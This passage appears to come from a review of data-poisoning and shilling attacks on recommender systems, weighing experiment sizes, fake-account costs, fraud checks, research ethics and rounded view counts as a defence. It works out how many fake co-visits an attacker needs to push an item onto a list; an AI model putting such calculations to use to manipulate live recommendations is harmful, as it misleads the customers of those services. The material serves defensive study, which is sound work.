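The smallest attack size that Mao and colleagues tested was 0.05% of users, which would be 500 fake accounts on a service with a million users. On MovieLens-1M it would be three, but their experiment used only one because they calculated the percentage from the half of the users that the attacker could see. One fake user can behave like an ordinary customer, but 500 that promote the same item are likely to share network addresses, active hours, chosen items or some other feature. An experiment with one fake user can't show whether a service would notice 500.

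Percentages can also exaggerate how many accounts an attacker needs. In the toy shop, the number of fake users that T needed to overtake B didn't depend on the total number of users. The new YouTube video needed fewer than 70 views although the site had an enormous number of users. In both cases, the amount of genuine activity involving the target and its competitors matters more. On a huge service, an attacker might be able to promote a niche product with a few dozen accounts, yet fail to promote a popular type of product with thousands. The ratio of fake interactions to genuine interactions with competing items would probably be a better guide than the percentage of users who are fake.

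The notes to *Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems*, an episode of the podcast Data Skeptic, give a figure of "as few as 500 fake profiles" for recommenders that compare users. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many users the platform has, because 500 profiles would be 8% of MovieLens-1M's users but a negligible share of Kuaishou's.

### Costs, fraud checks and scale

Most offline experiments treat fake accounts as free up to a fixed limit. Fake activity can be cheap. Xing and colleagues found sellers in 2013 offering 40,000 YouTube views for $15 and 10,000 subscribers for $30. But these prices are for single actions, while a fake user in a poisoning attack often needs 20 or 30 carefully chosen interactions and has to survive until the service trains on them. The 123Movies campaign suggests cheap activity may not last that long.

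Offline detectors usually have only the table of ratings or clicks, while a service also records where and when each request was made. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues recommend checking whether many users at one network address do the same thing, such as watching the same video. In their own tests, they varied the timing of visits and disguised their origin, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the low success rates on YouTube and Yelp. Some offline tests, however, give the defender help that a service wouldn't have, such as the 800 labelled fake users in Fang and colleagues' detector. Overall, leaving out a service's other records probably makes attacks look more effective than they would be.

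Offline tests also use small catalogues. Xing and colleagues chose random Amazon products from a list of 75,115,473 product numbers, although not all of those products were still on sale. Even the 455,412 clothing items in Cohen and colleagues' image attack are less than 1% of that. An item would have to be about 5.0 standard deviations above average to enter the top 20 of 75 million, by the same bell-curve estimate that gave 3.9 for the clothing catalogue.

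The volume of genuine data may matter more. MovieLens-1M contains about a million ratings in total, less than half the average view count of a single anchor video in the YouTube test. An attack that noticeably changes the links between films in MovieLens might have no visible effect on a video with millions of views, and genuine views keep arriving after the attack stops.

Services also override what their models learn from clicks. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues tried to get 50 products onto the Taobao homepage by changing an account's history, and none appeared. They concluded that Taobao used that space for products it wanted to promote. Amazon's preference for its own gift cards had a similar effect. The usual benchmarks contain no such commercial rules.

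### Experiments that would affect real people

A researcher who attacks a live service may change what its customers see. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues kept their tests small, used a private router and their own accounts, and avoided misleading comments. They wrote that the attacks using these accounts would affect only those accounts. But the likes and comments put 15 videos on lists that everyone could see, and the visits without accounts changed the public lists for 41 apps. The harm to other users was probably slight, since each test involved one extra suggestion on a page.

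They chose not to post fake reviews on Yelp, although they suspected that reviews would work better there than visits. Their results therefore show that Yelp resisted fake visits, but not whether it would resist fake reviews. Reverse Attack took a more cautious approach, collecting recommendations from live sites but running all its attacks offline.

As a result, live tests tend to cover the attacks that are least likely to mislead anyone. A service could test the others more safely by adding fake users to a private copy of its data and running its usual training and fraud checks. This would use the real catalogue and data volume without showing customers the results, but it would not measure how customers respond.

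### Showing less to outsiders

A service can also make an attacker's estimates less accurate by publishing less precise data. Yang and colleagues propose rounding down public view counts, so that a video with 3,827 views would show "3500+" with steps of 500, or "2000+" with steps of 2,000.

The earlier example shows roughly how much this would help. Suppose the attacker knows that item B shares 400 visits with anchor A, but knows B's total only from the displayed count. To be certain of overtaking B, the attacker must plan for the lowest total the display allows.

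| What the site shows for B | Possible number of visits | Fake co-visits needed to be certain |
|---|---|---|
| 3,827 | 3,827 | 117 |
| 3500+ | 3,500 to 3,999 | 130 |
| 2000+ | 2,000 to 3,999 | 251 |

Rounding view counts to steps of 500 hardly matters here, while steps of 2,000 roughly double the number of fake co-visits an attacker needs. Neither would protect a list of very popular items much, because 2,000 views is only about 0.05% of 3.8 million. Rounding every count to one significant figure, such as "3,000+" or "3 million+", would protect more and less popular items more evenly.

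An attacker who can see A's list can also add co-visits gradually and stop when T appears, which avoids most of the extra ones. The attack would still take 117 co-visits, whatever the site displays. Rounding would mainly make it harder to work out in advance which anchors need the fewest co-visits, and trying them one by one takes days.

Some attackers don't need exact counts. *PipAttack* (2021) describes an attack on federated recommenders that makes the target item's vector resemble those of popular items. The attack uses public information only to sort items by level of popularity, and a rough count such as "2000+" would often be enough for that. Any attacker who just needs a list of bestsellers could also often manage with rough counts.

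Rounding does little harm to ordinary users. The service can keep using exact counts internally, so recommendations don't get worse. They did get worse when Zhu and colleagues replaced part of each list with random popular items. Few viewers care whether a video has 3,500 or 3,827 views. New creators would lose more, because with steps of 2,000, a video with 1,900 views would look the same as one with none.

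Coarser public counts would also make manipulation harder for outsiders to study. Kuchhal and Li relied on exact public counts to detect YouTube removing views. If counts were shown in steps of 500, a loss of 136 views would change the displayed count only about a quarter of the time.
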